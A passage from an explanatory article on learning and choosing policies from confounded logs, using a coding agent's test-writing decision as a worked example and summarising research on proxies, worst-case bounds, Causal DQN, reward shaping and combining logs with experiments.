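Using proxies replaces ignorability with other assumptions. Among bugs of the same difficulty, the label must be unrelated to the agent's choice and to the older agent's result. Once difficulty and the action are fixed, the older agent's result must also be unrelated to the new outcome. An unusually strict test suite would break this last assumption by making both agents fail. Even small violations can bias the estimate. For example, if reviewers saw the agent's work and seeing a test made them 10 points more likely to label a bug hard, the estimate would be +18 points instead of +10.

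The proxies must also carry enough information to distinguish the relevant values of the confounder, a condition called *completeness*. If the older agent had fixed equal shares of easy and hard bugs, each pair of rows in the table would be identical and there would be no line to draw. A label with only two values also can't generally correct for three levels of difficulty.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports that its proxy method, PACE, earned 65 per cent more reward under confounding. The test environments were built for the paper, so the result doesn't show how often real logs contain suitable proxies.

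### Choosing under the bounds

Without an instrument or proxies, the team can choose a policy from the range of possible results. At Λ = 4, always writing a test would give a pass rate between 0.31 and 0.69, and always editing directly would give one between 0.44 and 0.81. Two common rules are:

- **Best worst case:** choose the policy with the highest lower limit. Direct editing wins, with 0.44 against 0.31.
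- **Least regret:** choose the policy that could fall short of the alternative by the smallest amount. Writing a test could cost 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50, and direct editing could cost 0.69 − 0.44 = 0.25. Direct editing wins again.

Both rules favour direct editing over the test, although the test raises the pass rate from 55 to 65 per cent. Direct editing is the cautious choice because it limits the possible loss. That doesn't show it is the better action, and a report should not present the choice as evidence that tests do harm.

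Allowing for more confounding would not correct the mistake. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) shows that the least-regret rule depends on the midpoint of the effect's bounds. For the coding log, that midpoint is negative at every Λ (−0.125 at Λ = 4 and −0.10 with no limit on confounding), so the rule always rejects the test.

Knowing the direction of the bias changes the decision. Hard bugs make the agent more likely to write a test and its fix less likely to pass. If the team is confident that no other confounder outweighs this, the pass rate must be at least the observed 0.50 with a test and at most 0.70 without one. The ranges become 0.50 to 0.69 with a test and 0.44 to 0.70 without one. Writing a test now has the better worst case and a smaller maximum regret (0.20, compared with 0.25 for direct editing), so it is now the choice under both rules.

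The team can also leave the decision to the agent. Its current behaviour passes 60 per cent of the time, and hidden confounders don't make that figure uncertain as long as future bugs resemble past ones. This pass rate is better than the worst case of either fixed rule at Λ = 4. Leaving the decision to the agent also has the smallest maximum regret of the three options, 0.81 − 0.60 = 0.21. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that when the bounds are too wide to justify compulsory assignment to a social programme, letting people choose may make use of information only they have.

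If the team has to override the agent, it can start a random third of the runs with a test, which limits the regret to 17 points, compared with 25 for always editing directly. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of decision theory for policy choice, the least-regret approach generally leads to mixed rules like this one, and many can be equally good. One proposal is to pick the rule that randomises least often. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) studies such rules for cases where the bounds come from a noisy estimate. A random split also helps an agent developer because the randomised runs serve as an experiment.

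### Training a policy for the worst case

A long task may have too many possible policies to compare one by one. In October 2025, *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* introduced Causal DQN, which trains a policy on worst-case values. Causal DQN adapts the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action in each state.

Let p be the probability that the demonstrator, the agent that produced the data, takes action a in state s. The worst-case value is

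Q(s, a) = p × [average reward + γ × average value of the next state] + (1 − p) × [lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst state],

where γ discounts later rewards. The ordinary estimate gets weight p, and the method assumes the worst for the cases in which the demonstrator did something else. For the coding log, with its single decision, this gives 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 for a test and 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 for direct editing. Causal DQN would therefore make the same mistake as the cautious rules.

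The researchers tested it on 12 Atari games. They created the confounding by hiding parts of the screen from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, they hid the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look more effective to the learner than they are.

| Method | Source of data | Average score |
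|---|---|---|
| Causal DQN | Demonstrator | 1.04 |
| DQN | Demonstrator | 0.10 |
| DQN with memory | Demonstrator | 0.09 |
| DQN | Its own play on the masked screen | 0.13 |

Random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Each learner trained for a million steps. Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, perhaps because the masks hid distracting details that the demonstrator relied on. With a stronger demonstrator, its score averaged 0.55, while the other methods stayed near zero.

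These large differences don't show how much of the other methods' failure came from confounding. A standard DQN can also misjudge actions the demonstrator rarely takes, even when nothing is hidden. The comparison did not include a DQN trained on the demonstrator's unmasked data or a method that only imitates the demonstrator. Causal DQN gives low values to rare actions, so some of its success may come from staying close to what the demonstrator usually did.

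The theory also assumes that the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, but an opponent's position in Pong persists from one step to the next. The detailed version of the algorithm sometimes replaces the demonstrator's action with a random one, which is impossible with a fixed log. Performance also depends on coverage. In Boxing, the stronger demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the mask hid, and Causal DQN lost. When the researchers hid the other half instead, Causal DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

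In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) study logs that contain an expert's actions but no rewards. In one of their simulated mazes, wind affects both a robot's compass and the difficulty of reaching the goal, so they remove the compass from the policy's inputs. Their methods averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate, while methods that used every input almost always failed. Choosing which inputs to remove requires knowing the causal graph, and here too the researchers added the confounders themselves.

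### Using the log as a hint

If the agent can practise, a confounded log can guide its learning without deciding the final policy. In February 2026, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, used a log to estimate the highest value that each state could have. They then gave a learning agent a bonus for moving towards promising states:

new reward = reward + γφ(next state) − φ(current state),

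where φ is the estimated upper limit. Over a run, the bonuses cancel except at the ends, so they don't change which policy is best. A misleading φ can slow learning, but it can't make a bad policy optimal.

The researchers created the confounding artificially, making 18 test settings from six simulated robot tasks by deleting measurements such as the angle of a hopping robot's thigh. They compared their method with an agent that got no bonuses, two other ways of calculating bonuses and an agent with memory. The table gives each method's average score relative to the agent without bonuses, and the average over the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

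| Method | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bonuses from Conservative Q-Learning | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Bonuses from a reward function learned from demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Memory, no bonuses | 1.93 | 0.88 |
| Bonuses from causal upper limits | 1.29 | 1.09 |

Agents trained with the causal bonuses outscored agents trained without bonuses in 15 of the 18 settings, though often by less than the variation between training runs. Without the thigh angle, the hopper scored 2,762 with the causal bonuses and 1,450 without any. When the researchers deleted all of its joint and torso positions, neither agent learned to hop.

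The agent with memory had the highest mean because it did extremely well in a few settings, although it did much worse than the others on most of the harder tasks. In one hopper setting, it scored 3,468, while the agent with no bonuses scored 372. It probably worked out the missing measurements from earlier observations, so a team should check whether the agent's history reveals the hidden variable before relying on bounds.

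Juliani and colleagues had to approximate their upper limit for continuous actions, because any exact action has probability zero. The learned φ is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper limit, but the bonuses still don't change which policy is best.

### Ruling out actions before exploring

A log can also reduce the number of experiments needed by ruling out options that can't be best. *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders* (Azizi, Boeken and colleagues, 2024) does this with bounds that hold however strong the confounding is. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the bound on an action's success probability has a width of 1 minus the probability that the logged policy took that action. When there are two actions, a single log can never rule either out, but logs from policies that choose actions at different rates can.

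Suppose that the coding team had two more logs covering the same mix of bugs:

- One agent wrote a test for every hard bug and 90 per cent of easy ones. At least 60.5 per cent of its runs had a test and passed, and only 5 per cent had no test. The pass rate for always writing a test is therefore between 60.5 and 65.5 per cent.
- Another edited directly on every easy bug and 90 per cent of hard ones. By the same reasoning, the pass rate for always editing directly is between 53.5 and 58.5 per cent.

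These ranges don't overlap, so the test is better, even though difficulty influenced both agents and neither log recorded it. Such logs are hard to get because someone has to run agents that almost always take the same action, including actions that may be bad.

When the ranges still overlap, Azizi and colleagues use them to guide exploration. Bounds from the log rule out impossible models of the environment before the agent starts. The agent then repeatedly draws a model from those it considers plausible, follows the best policy for that model and updates its beliefs. In three small simulated environments, using the bounds reduced the reward lost during learning, mostly in the first few episodes, and a second log helped considerably more. The method assumes that the confounder takes a fresh value at each step, so it would fail in longer runs if the confounder were a fixed task difficulty.

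*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) combines logs and experiments by fitting one model with a hidden variable to both. In the paper's example, button A opens a door when a light is red, which is 60 per cent of the time, and button B opens it when the light is green. If a person who can see the colour always presses the right button, a log of their choices shows both buttons working every time. A colour-blind person would open the door 60 per cent of the time with A and 40 per cent with B. The combined model has to explain both kinds of data, so it can learn from the log without treating the first person's success as the effect of the button. The researchers prove that the log helps when it is large enough. Their experiments used toy problems.

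The team also has to decide how to divide new runs between actions. *Producing Policy Recommendations* describes a design that first splits them equally, then gives more to the action whose outcomes vary more. With pass rates of 65 and 55 per cent, the two actions' outcomes vary almost equally, so the coding team would gain little from this design over an equal split.

### Waiting for a better log

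A team can reasonably decline to draw a conclusion if it uses the time to start recording the missing data. For the coding agent, these are the inputs that the audit found missing, such as the files the agent read. If the log then captured difficulty completely, about 780 new runs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 10-point effect, only slightly more than the 750 needed for an experiment. But the estimate would still depend on there being no other hidden confounder.

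Waiting keeps the agent's pass rate at its current 60 per cent, whereas always writing a test would raise it to 65 per cent. Over 1,000 runs, waiting would mean about 50 fewer successful fixes.

### Which choice fits

| Choice | What speaks for it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Past runs contain a random influence on the action | Needs many runs, and a small direct effect on the outcome can mislead |
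| Proxies | The log has two separate traces of the confounder | Shared errors or too little information |
| Cautious rule | A decision is urgent and experiments are unsafe | May reject the better action |
| Worst-case training | The task has many steps, and the log covers what the learner can see | Little evidence outside artificial tests |
| Log plus exploration | Failed runs are cheap and the agent can practise | Some bad runs while it learns |
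| Wait and record more | Current behaviour is acceptable | Lost improvement in the meantime |

A coding agent that works on copies of a repository can fail without doing much damage, so the team should usually run the experiment and record the missing files at the same time. If a failed run could delete a customer's data, it would be safer to keep the current behaviour and look for an instrumental variable in past runs. If the current behaviour is dangerous, waiting is also risky, and the team may have to act on the bounds on the effect.
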